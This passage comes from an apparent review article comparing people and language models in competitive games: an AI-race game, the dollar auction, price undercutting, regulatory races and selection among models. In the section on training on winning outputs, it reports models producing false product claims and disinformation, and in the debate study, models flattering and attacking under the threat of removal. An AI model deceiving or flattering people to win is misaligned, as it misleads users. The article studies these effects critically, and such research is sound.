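| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
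| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe most often, but did so less as the risk rose. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every risk level, including the one where both copies would have earned slightly more by always choosing Unsafe. A low Unsafe rate therefore doesn't show that a model took the risk into account. GPT-5-nano may have chosen Safe because of the word itself, since developers train models to avoid unsafe behaviour. The people who played saw the same words but had not been trained in this way.

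Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at 10 per cent and in almost none at 90 per cent. It chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time on average over the three levels, so it must have rarely done so at 60 per cent either.

At each risk level, Opus 5's choice is the better constant policy for a pair of identical players. At 10 per cent, two players who always choose Unsafe expect 61.2 each, compared with 59 if they always choose Safe. At the higher levels, always choosing Safe still gives an expected 59 each, while always choosing Unsafe gives 27.2 or 6.8, depending on the level. Opus 5 may have worked this out, or it may just treat 10 per cent as a small risk and 60 per cent as a large one. Races with a maximum risk of 12 and 15 per cent would help distinguish these explanations, because the better policy changes at about 13 per cent.

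A pair of Opus 5 copies did well at the higher risk levels partly because neither tried to finish half a step ahead of the other. A company that stayed Safe for all nine rounds would earn 8.6 against a rival that chose Unsafe just once, while the rival's expected payoff would be at least 99. The races between copies don't show how Opus 5 would respond to such a rival.

### Why similar averages can mislead

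GPT-5.4-nano's Unsafe rate of 54 per cent is almost the same as the human rate but seems to have arisen differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program on each group of players to predict the next choice from five facts: the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. They measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions. The rival's last move made up 48 per cent of the total contribution for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano.

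The program could hardly predict GPT-5.4-nano's decisions. Given one Unsafe and one Safe decision, it would pick out the Unsafe one 56 per cent of the time, while guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. For people the figure was 62 per cent, so they weren't very predictable either.

Claude Sonnet 5 looks the most human on this test because the rival's last move makes up 51 per cent of the contribution. But the rival was another copy of Sonnet 5, and copies tend to make the same choice at the same risk level, so the rival's last move can predict the model's next choice even if the model ignores its rival. Pham and colleagues reject Opus 5's apparent reciprocity for this reason, and the same objection may apply in part to Sonnet 5.

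*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares nine openly available models with people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas on a network, where each player plays only with its neighbours. It similarly reports that the models behaved like people at the group level but not as individuals.

### One model against a crowd

To compare strategies as well as averages, Pham and colleagues used a program to group players whose first five rounds were similar. People appeared in all 11 groups, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three groups in which players mostly chose Safe.

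In a second analysis, they divided the human players into four types and assigned each model's play to the closest type. Cautious starters mostly open with Safe. Aggressive starters open with Unsafe and tend to respond to their rival. Catch-up players react more to their position. Persisters tend to repeat their own last move. The table shows the percentage of each player's records assigned to each type.

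| Player | Cautious starter | Aggressive starter | Catch-up | Persister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52 | 33 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 78 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 83 | 17 | 0 |

The boundaries between the types are blurred, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.4-nano appears under every type, but its choices were nearly unpredictable, and a player that chose at random would also appear under every type.

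Other studies have reported similar findings. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares people with language models in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. Both people and models used simple rules of thumb, but the models applied them more rigidly. After a loss at rock-paper-scissors, many models made the same kind of switch more than 60 per cent of the time, while people followed several different patterns. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons of models and people in strategic games, including one market experiment in which the models' behaviour varied less than people's.

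The comparison in the AI race is somewhat unfair to the models, however, because the human sample contains 340 different people, while each model is one player who appears 60 times. One person who played 30 races might also show a narrow range of behaviour. A fairer comparison would be between the people and a group of different models, and the seven models together cover almost the whole range from cautious to reckless. The contrast still helps predict what would happen if many companies relied on the same model, since the companies' behaviour could then vary much less than that of the people the model replaced.

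### How far the two studies can be compared

The same payoffs produced very different rates of Unsafe play, so the game alone doesn't determine how players behave. The studies can't show whether a model would race more or less than a person under the same conditions, because the people and the models played under slightly different ones.

People played strangers for money, while each model played copies of itself for only points in a text. Each model therefore met only rivals as cautious or reckless as itself. If players respond to what their rival does, this alone could push the models' averages further apart. Races between people and models, and between different models, would remove this problem.

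Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains why experiments of this kind need extra care. Researchers who measure a model's accuracy can hold back some test questions until the end, but a behavioural experiment has no equivalent set of questions. Researchers can easily rerun it with a slightly different prompt, and readers may never learn how many versions they tried before the one they reported.

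### What one sentence can do

People's appetite for risk had little effect on how often they chose Unsafe in the race, with average rates between 49 and 62 per cent whichever gamble they had chosen. The models' choices depended very strongly on the persona, a sentence in the prompt that describes the model as a particular kind of decision-maker.

Pham and colleagues wrote six personas based on the six gambles, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. They tested them on five of the seven models and on two others, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Replacing the most cautious persona with the boldest raised the Unsafe rate by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 61 for Claude Sonnet 5, 82 for Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

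These shifts don't show that models have stronger attitudes to risk than people do. The gamble measured attitudes that people already had, while a model that acts out a persona is following an instruction. Many of the human players would probably have chosen Unsafe more often too if they had been told to act as a reckless chief executive.

The result limits what anyone can conclude from the rates without a persona. Opus 5's 33 per cent describes the model with one prompt, and a company using the model could change the rate greatly with one sentence. Personas don't always have such a large effect, though. In the crisis near Taiwan, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between simulated teams of pacifists and teams of sociopaths.

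### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five copies of the same model, using only the two OpenAI nano models and no personas. Neither model's Unsafe rate rose steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16 per cent with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's was 84, 87 and 84 per cent.

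GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe far more often in these races than in its two-player races. Pham and colleagues did not run a two-player version with matching conditions, and they warn that the prompts also became longer, so the extra rivals may not explain the difference.

Adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies share a market worth 4, and each pays 1 to work safely. If all of them choose Safe, each earns 0.33 a round with three companies, nothing with four, and −0.2 with five. If all choose Unsafe, each earns 1 more than that. Companies that all finish level also split the prize more ways. As a result, all choosing Safe is better than all choosing Unsafe only when the maximum risk exceeds about 20 per cent with three companies, 26 per cent with four and 33 per cent with five. The three risk levels in the experiment remain on the same sides of these thresholds, but the advantage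 of choosing Safe shrinks at the higher levels.

In larger groups, GPT-5-nano without a persona chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it led or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when it was alone in last place. This difference resembles the pattern that Domingos and Han describe, but it may not be an effect of falling behind. All the companies are tied for the lead as long as nobody has chosen Unsafe, so the most cautious races count almost entirely as play by leaders. That lowers the leaders' rate even if position has no effect.

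With the two boldest personas, the order was reversed, and GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time in the lead and 50 per cent in last place. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because companies that choose Unsafe often end up in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's rate hardly varied with position. Without a persona, it was 84 per cent for leaders and 87 per cent for companies in last place.

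### Do the models understand the race?

A model can give a valid answer in every round without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues therefore designed a comprehension check to test whether an agent can recall the rules, track the state and work out the payoffs. They asked one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 41 questions in various forms and collected 685 answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

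| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100 |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4 |
| Scoring a finished race | 53.3 |
| Working out the current state from past moves | 37.0 |
| Working out the next state after a move | 22.2 |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7 |

Qwen could state that Unsafe moves a company 1.5 steps but usually couldn't update the positions correctly. During the race, the prompt gives each agent the current state, so the agent doesn't have to remember every move. But it must look ahead to judge whether an Unsafe round is worth the risk, which requires the two skills on which Qwen did worst. When Pham and colleagues included a correct calculation with the question, Qwen's overall accuracy rose from 52 to 76 per cent.

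They argue that such a check should come before any interpretation of a model's strategy, but they gave it to none of the seven models in the main comparison. The human players, by contrast, had to pass a test before they could race. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and a recent model such as Claude Opus 5 would probably do much better. Without a test, though, nobody can tell whether GPT-5-nano stayed Safe because it judged the odds or because it misread them.

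Changes in presentation may also have affected play. In one experiment, Pham and colleagues gave agents a card showing the payoff, progress and risk that would follow from each pair of choices. The rules stayed the same, but the Unsafe rate rose from 52 to 61 per cent. The uncertainty ranges for the two rates overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The agents' average payoff hardly changed.

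Another experiment put the race into eight stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Qwen never chose Unsafe in the story about technology, whatever the risk, while in the other stories it chose Unsafe between zero and about a third of the time. The choice of letter also seemed to matter, since six of the stories produced different behaviour from a version without a story when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe.

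A player who understood the rules would have no reason to care which letter meant Safe. Pham and colleagues caution that they did not vary the letters independently of the repeated runs. Qwen also failed the comprehension check again in this version, with only 12.5 per cent of its state updates correct. The researchers did not try neutral letters on the seven main models, which would show whether GPT-5-nano and the Gemini models still differ so much when neither option has "safe" in its name.

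## Bidding more than the prize is worth

In the AI-race game, the company that came second kept what it had earned along the way. In many contests, the losers also pay to compete. A lobbyist who fails to win a public contract doesn't get back the money spent on lobbying, and a firm whose rival finishes first doesn't get back what it spent on research. Economists call a contest all-pay if every bidder pays their own bid but only the highest bidder wins the prize.

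The best-known example is the game in Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Shubik recommended playing it at a party, with a large crowd in high spirits. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes his report that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon".

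### Why each bidder makes one more bid

Suppose the prize is worth 100 points, bids rise in steps of 5, and two bidders, A and B, each pay their own last bid, win or lose. A has bid 95 and B has bid 100. If A stops, A loses 95. If A bids 105 and B stops, A loses only 5, so A bids. Now B can stop and lose 100, or bid 110 and lose only 10 if A stops. If B bids, A faces the same choice again.

This reasoning leaves out the chance that the rival will keep bidding. A loses the 95 either way, so A is deciding whether to pay another 10 for a chance to win 100. That is worthwhile if the chance that B stops is above 10 per cent. The same condition applies when A has bid 5 and B has bid 10, or when A has bid 995 and B has bid 1,000. It doesn't change when the bids reach 50 and 55, at which point the two bidders together pay more than the prize is worth, or when the higher bid passes 100 and even the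 winner loses money.

A bidder can therefore pay far more than 100 without committing the sunk-cost error, which is letting money that can no longer be recovered influence a decision. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) illustrates the error with two friends who drive through a snowstorm to a basketball game because their tickets were expensive.

The two explanations predict different behaviour. A forward-looking bidder is as willing to raise from 5 as from 95, provided the rival is one step ahead and equally likely to stop in both cases. A bidder who commits the sunk-cost error becomes more willing to raise as the amount already spent grows. Someone who believes the rival is making this error should drop out early, because the rival will become less likely to stop as the bidding continues.

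### How rational bidders might avoid a fight

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, works out what two rational bidders would do if each had the same limited budget and both knew it. With $2.50 each, or 250 points on the scale used here, the first bidder should open at 60 and the other should stay silent. The reasoning starts from the budget and works backwards:

1. Nobody can top a bid of 250. A bidder who has already bid 155 would pay only 95 more to reach it, so that bidder would jump to 250 if challenged.
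2. Leading at 155 is therefore as good as winning. A rival at 150 or below would have to pay at least 100 more to reach 250 first, which is no better than stopping.
3. A bidder at 60 would pay 95 more to reach 155, so leading at 60 is as good as winning too.
4. A rival who has bid nothing would need to pay 155 to get into a safe position. The rival stays silent, and the first bidder gets 100 for 60.

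O'Neill concludes that the dollar auction is "not innately a trap", unlike the prisoner's dilemma, and that it exploits some irrationality in the bidders. But his solution depends heavily on the budget. The same steps give an opening bid of 5 if each bidder has 195 points and 95 if each has 190. People playing at a party rarely know each other's budgets that exactly.

Later work found that rational bidders can escalate after all. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) summarises two replies to O'Neill. Wolfgang Leininger found equilibria with escalation in which bidders choose partly at random. Gabrielle Demange showed that if bidders are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation.

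*Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) removes the budget limit. In one equilibrium, the bidder who is behind raises with probability 1 − 2δ/v, where δ is the size of a step and v is the value of the prize. With steps of 5 and a prize of 100, that probability is 90 per cent. A raise then costs two steps, or 10, and has a 10 per cent chance of winning the 100 at once, so the bidder does equally well by raising or stopping.

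Two bidders who fight like this from bids of 5 and 10 make nine more raises on average. In about 39 per cent of such fights they pay more than 100 between them, and in about one in seven the winning bid is above 100. One auction in which a dollar sells for three dollars is therefore weak evidence that anyone made a mistake. Regular losses would be better evidence, because Ødegaard and Zheng prove that in equilibrium the bidders' average total payment never exceeds the value of the prize. Shubik's stories of auctions at parties suggest regular losses, but he gave no systematic record.

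The game also has an equilibrium in which the bidding stops at 5, because everyone expects a second bid to start a bidding war that is worth nothing to whoever starts it. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that real bidders may escalate because they fail to coordinate on an outcome like this.

A third bidder can make the bidding less wasteful. *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, a later article, describes equilibria in which the bidder in third place keeps trying to catch up and the one in second sometimes pauses to let the third catch up. Together, the three then keep more of the prize's value than they would if the third dropped out and left the other two to bid against each other.

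Spite makes overbidding worse. Waniek and colleagues consider a bidder who values a rival's loss as well as their own profit, like enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If budgets are equal and the rival follows O'Neill's strategy, a strongly spiteful bidder wins the prize and can almost always make the rival spend most of their budget.

### People bidding against people and machines

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran a version of the dollar auction with 1,395 people in Britain. Each of the 1,033 pairs consisted of either two people or a person and an AI agent. Each pair played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points, bidding in steps of 5, and both bidders paid. Either bidder could raise at any moment, even when already ahead. Only the bidder who was behind could end a round, either by conceding or by doing nothing for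 10 seconds.

Ferraz and Houf varied what people were told about their opponent separately from who the opponent was. They described the opponent as a human, an AI trained to imitate humans, an AI trained to play optimally, "an AI", one of two equally likely types, or just "an opponent". Every description was true, so some combinations of description and opponent were impossible.

The agents were neural networks trained on about 104,000 decisions by 206 pairs of people. They were not language models. One copied typical play, and the other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well. Neither learned from the person it faced.

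The outcome was each pair's average closing price, meaning the highest bid when a round ended. For two people who were told nothing about each other, the estimated median was 56.2 points. The table shows how each change affected the median when nothing else changed.

| Change | Effect in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the opponent was or might be human | +6.7 | 0.021 |
| Told that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | 0.013 |
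| Told that it was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | 0.93 |
| Told that it was or might be "an AI" | −3.2 | 0.28 |
| Faced the imitating agent | −9.3 | 0.016 |
| Faced the optimising agent | −9.3 | 0.004 |

Across all conditions, 14.2 per cent of pairs averaged more than 100 over the 30 rounds, and 3.8 per cent averaged at least 200. The median pair averaged 50. At that level, if the loser of a round is one step behind, at 45, the two together pay 95, nearly the full value of the 100 prize.

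Two people could have done much better by taking turns. If each had won 15 rounds at a price of 5, each would have earned 1,425 points. Some pairs did settle into an arrangement like this, but both players finished in profit in only 14.9 per cent of human pairs. The figure was 5.1 per cent for pairs with an AI agent, even though prices in those pairs were lower.

The agents' design probably explains much of this gap. They learned from 206 pairs of players who rarely cooperated, and both players made a profit in only 28 of those pairs. The agents also never conceded when they were just one step behind, so a person could win a round only by raising again while already ahead, not by opening at 5 and waiting for the agent to concede. Ferraz and Houf therefore attribute the result to these agents rather than to machines in general.

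Much of the bidding happened outside the trap, when people raised their bids while already ahead. For the typical person, these raises made up 54 per cent of what their bids added to the price. The two descriptions that changed prices also changed how often people raised while ahead, but had no detectable effect on how often they answered a rival's bid.

Raising while ahead can make sense because it makes overtaking more expensive. A rival at 95 would have to add 10 to overtake a bid of 100, but 30 to overtake a bid of 120. Ferraz and Houf suggest that people become more competitive when their opponent might be human, while pushing ahead seems futile to them against a machine that plays optimally. Their data can't confirm this, and they describe the analysis of individual bids as exploratory.

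It is also unclear whether people believed what they read. Among those told for certain that they faced a human, 61 per cent guessed at the end that they had faced an AI. Ferraz and Houf note that people recognised the agents about 90 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they could tell agents from humans, since 67 per cent of those who faced a human also guessed AI.

Two features of the design weaken the results. Each condition ran as a separate session, so differences between the sessions could account for some of the effects. People also couldn't lose money, unlike Shubik's bidders, who had to pay. They earned a penny for every 5 points, but a negative balance just meant no bonus. Someone 500 points down could keep bidding with almost nothing to lose, which may have produced some of the highest prices.

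### When a language model backs a failing investment

Barkett and colleagues used a classic investment task to test one language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, directly for the sunk-cost error. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies. In the first study, the model acted as a finance executive and chose which of a company's two divisions would get $10 million for research. It then learned how that division had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first choice.

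In the original experiment, people were most likely to keep investing when they had made the first choice themselves and it had gone badly. The table shows how much of the $20 million was given by o4-mini to the division that had received the first investment. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Who made the first choice | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.65 | 14.41 |
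| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

The model, o4-mini, moved money away from failing divisions, and slightly more so when it had chosen them itself. But it may have learned the right answer in training. The predecessor trials kept the dates 1967 and 1972, and the case is famous enough that the training data probably included discussions of it.

In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first choice. It never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division. It also supported moving money away from a successful division in 86 per cent of trials, which is puzzling because it had done the opposite as an investor. Faulty scoring may explain this.

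Escalation appeared in the third study, where two agents exchanged three rounds of messages about a first choice that had gone badly. They escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials when they were peers who decided jointly, and in 46.2 per cent when one was a vice-president and the other only an adviser.

These rates need checking before anyone relies on them. Barkett and colleagues report the same two figures, 46.2 and 99.2 per cent, as the average share of money that each group gave to the consumer division. Groups of nearly equal size with those averages can't have an overall average of 48.7 per cent, as the paper reports. The researchers also didn't score single agents on the same measure, so the study doesn't show how much discussion itself increased escalation.

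In the fourth study, the model played an executive under heavy pressure, who had championed one division for over 20 years and was now going through a divorce, with a child's college fees to pay. The division was in decline and its rival was gaining ground. The model gave the declining division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60 per cent in nearly every trial.

This isn't clear evidence of a sunk-cost error either. The executive's stock options were tied to the declining division, which gave a selfish executive a reason to support it that had nothing to do with past spending. The prompt also gave the model a persona, and personas had greatly changed other models' choices in the AI race. A version with the same history but no stock options would show whether the history mattered.

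### The comparison nobody has made

Neither experiment shows whether language models would overbid more or less than people in the same auction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, dated May 2026, found no published comparison of the two in an all-pay auction, or in a Tullock contest, where a higher bid raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. None seems to have appeared by early October 2026, although a recent preprint is easy to miss.

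The closest studies use different games. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed language models in a Colonel Blotto tournament, where players divide a fixed force among several battlefields. Because the total is fixed, players can't be drawn into committing more. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) has language models play a war of attrition, in which both sides' losses grow until one gives up, but it compares their play with equilibrium play, not with human behaviour.

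*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people in more ordinary auctions. Three large models without extended reasoning strayed furthest from theory in much the same kinds of auction as people did. A reasoning model bid almost exactly in line with theory when each bidder knew what the prize was worth to them.

That skill might not carry over to the dollar auction, where the best bid depends on whether the rival will stop. A model could also repeat a textbook warning about the game without being able to play it. A useful test would leave out the game's name and start some players with a bid of 5 against a rival's 10, and others with 95 against 100. If the players who had already bid more raised more often, even though they had the same expectations about their rival, that would suggest the sunk-cost error.

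## Undercutting and selection: races to the bottom

Sellers who compete on price try to win by asking for less, whereas bidders in the dollar auction try to win by offering more. In the simplest case, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described in 1883, several sellers offer the same product, each sets a price without knowing the others' prices, and every customer buys from the cheapest.

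### Down to cost

Suppose three sellers each pay a wholesale price of 10 per unit for the product. There are 200 possible customers, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between 10 and 30. If all three sellers charge 20, 100 customers buy and the sellers make a combined profit of 1,000, the most they can make together, or about 333 each.

A seller who drops its price to 19.99 gets every customer and earns almost 1,000. The others then do better by charging 19.98, and so on. The undercutting stops at 10, where a seller who charged less would lose money and one who charged more would get no customers. (If prices move in whole pennies, it can also stop at 10.01.) Two sellers are enough to push the price this low, and adding more doesn't change the result.

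### How repetition holds the price up

If the sellers meet every week, they can protect a price of 20 by threatening that if anyone undercuts it, everyone will charge 10 from then on. Economists call this threat a grim trigger. Whether it works depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. This factor is below 1 if the sellers are impatient or the market might close before then.

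Let M be the sellers' combined profit per round at the agreed price and n the number of sellers.

1. A seller who keeps to the price earns M/n every round. The total is worth M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + ...), or M/(n(1 − δ)).
2. A seller who undercuts earns almost M at once and nothing afterwards.
3. Keeping to the price is therefore at least as good if M/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which gives δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

To hold the price up, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and eight need 0.875. At 0.9, at most ten sellers can do it. M cancels out, so sellers who are patient enough to keep the price at 11 can also keep it at 20.

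The threat also depends on how soon the others respond. If they need two rounds, the seller who undercuts takes M twice, and the requirement rises to the square root of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.82 for three sellers and 0.94 for eight. Secret discounts therefore make a high price harder to sustain, and a public price list makes it easier.

As the folk theorem implies, charging 10 in every round is an equilibrium too.

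### Undercutting between governments

Governments can undercut one another by lowering taxes on company profits. Suppose a small country taxes 100 billion of profits at 30 per cent and collects 30 billion. If a cut to 20 per cent attracts another 100 billion of profits from abroad, it collects 40 billion. A country with 1,000 billion of profits at home that made the same cut and attracted the same 100 billion would collect 220 billion instead of 300 billion. Small countries therefore have more reason to cut first, and large ones must then follow or lose profits to them.

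The average corporate tax rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to about 24 per cent in the early 2020s. *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 of these countries between 1983 and 1999 and found that governments responded to cuts elsewhere with cuts of their own. But rates have stayed well above zero because many companies can't easily move. Revenue from these taxes has also held up as a share of national income, partly because governments allowed fewer deductions as they lowered rates.

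Company law is a harder case to judge. An American company can choose the law of any state, wherever it does business, and it pays the state it chooses. More than half of large listed companies have chosen Delaware. William Cary, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that Delaware had won this business by favouring managers over shareholders, and that other states were weakening their own laws to compete. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares if the law lets managers cheat them, so managers have a reason to choose law that protects investors.

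The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, as Winter would expect. Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage applied only to small companies and disappeared after 1996. More recent events fit Cary's account better. In March 2025, after Tesla and several other companies had moved their legal home to other states, Delaware gave controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits.

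Competition can also raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel describes how California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers wanted to sell there, so they built cleaner cars. Other states could then adopt the same limits at little extra cost to the industry, and Congress later tightened the national standard. Vogel calls this the California effect.

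California's rule applied to every car sold in the state, so a carmaker could escape it only by giving up a huge market. A company that dislikes Delaware's law can reincorporate in another state and keep its customers. Labour standards are closer to the Delaware case, since a manufacturer can move its factory abroad and still export. Davies and Vadlamannati reported in 2013 that countries tended to weaken their labour standards when others did, more through lax enforcement than through new laws. But David Wheeler found in 2001 that air pollution had fallen in major cities in China, Brazil and Mexico while those countries attracted large amounts of foreign investment, although it might have fallen faster without the competition.

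### Decline that nobody chose

In all these cases, somebody decides to undercut. Standards can also fall through selection, when people copy whatever does better, as the developers did in Han and colleagues' model. Customers select when they switch to the product that worked for a friend, investors when they fund the company that grew fastest, and AI developers when they train a model on the outputs that got the best response.

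Suppose one seller in ten exaggerates, and exaggeration wins 55 per cent of contests against honest sellers. In each round, sellers compete in random pairs, and both then adopt the winner's style. Exaggerators pass half of the sellers after 23 rounds and nine tenths after about 44. No seller has to intend this or even know why the winning style won. A small advantage is enough if the copying continues, but a rule or habit that stops sellers from copying the winner would stop the decline in honesty.

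### Training on whatever wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this kind of selection makes language models less truthful. The title comes from a Scott Alexander essay in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for a political candidate and posting about a news story.

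El and Zou had a model write two messages from the same source text. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of these people preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout and used GPT-4o to check the messages for problems.

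The table shows the results for text feedback, in per cent. A win rate of 50 would mean training gave no advantage.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | False product claims | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | False product claims | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 |
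| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Populist campaign messages and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour also became more common for both models. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description had not mentioned.

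The most widely quoted figures, from the abstract, make the sales result look stronger than it is. They pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14.0 per cent rise is from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or three or four more out of 1,024. Three checks of the untrained Llama gave rates between 1.76 and 2.54 per cent, so this difference could easily be noise. Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be noise.

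The link between winning and lying is also weaker than the title suggests. After training, Qwen made more false product claims but hardly won more sales, while Llama won more readers on social media with less disinformation. El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones, but a comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from the audience's preferences rather than from the training itself.

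El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. On average, the trained models won at least as often as before. Populism and false product claims rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. How much less truthful the models become therefore depends on the audience.

People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. GPT-4o found no false claims in about 97 per cent of the pitches, so this result doesn't mean that people preferred false claims. The experiment covers only one step of a race. Each model competed with its own messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rival trained in response would have gone further.

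### Imitation among hundreds of users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, followed selection over many steps. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. Each model then turned each of its strategies into a short program, which played the game without further help.

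In the first game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it. Contributions double, and everyone shares them equally. If all contribute, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. In the second game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a stock that regrows only if enough of them hold back.

Each of 512 simulated users had one model and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, each user played four games and then compared payoffs with another user chosen at random. If the two had done equally well, the user copied the other half the time, and the largest possible difference in payoffs raised that chance only to 73 per cent. This weak preference for success produced the following results after 2,000 generations, where a welfare of 100 is the best total the group could have reached and 0 is the worst.

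| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling contributions | 60% | 65 | 89% | 4 |
| Reaching a threshold | 82% | 57 | 91% | 23 |
| Harvesting a stock | 44% | 91 | 81% | 15 |

Group size changes the payoffs in the first game. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more in their makeup. Willis and colleagues suggest that some groups of four contain only public-spirited users, who then do very well and attract imitators. A group of 64 almost never contains only such users.

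The selfish strategies that did best differed in how selfish they were. In the first game, Gemini's cooperated often enough to keep welfare fairly high when they played only each other. But in the groups of 64, Gemini's selfish strategies ended up with 16 per cent of users, while GPT-5.4 Mini's ended up with 65 per cent. If real users chose assistants this way, a developer that made its model more considerate could lose users to a less considerate rival.

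People may not choose assistants by payoff alone. The simulation leaves out loyalty, switching costs and any other reason to prefer one assistant over another. Its players are also anonymous and can't talk to each other. Any simple self-interested players would face the same pressure under these rules, so the collapse is mainly evidence about the situation. The simulation also had no human strategies for comparison.

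Selection can also favour cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a game in which one player can give up something to benefit another. Some of their populations developed norms that rewarded cooperators. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) used a game based on diners who split a bill equally and are tempted to order the expensive dish. Heavier punishment led agents that imitated others to adopt cooperative strategies.

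### Competing to win an argument

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of competitive pressure without any training or imitation. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the models were told in the prompt that only one agent could win and that the loser would "be removed from the platform".

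A separate model scored each answer for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. The over-competition score in the table is the average of these scores, and higher is worse. Quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of correct answers for the search questions and the factual accuracy of claims for the other tasks.

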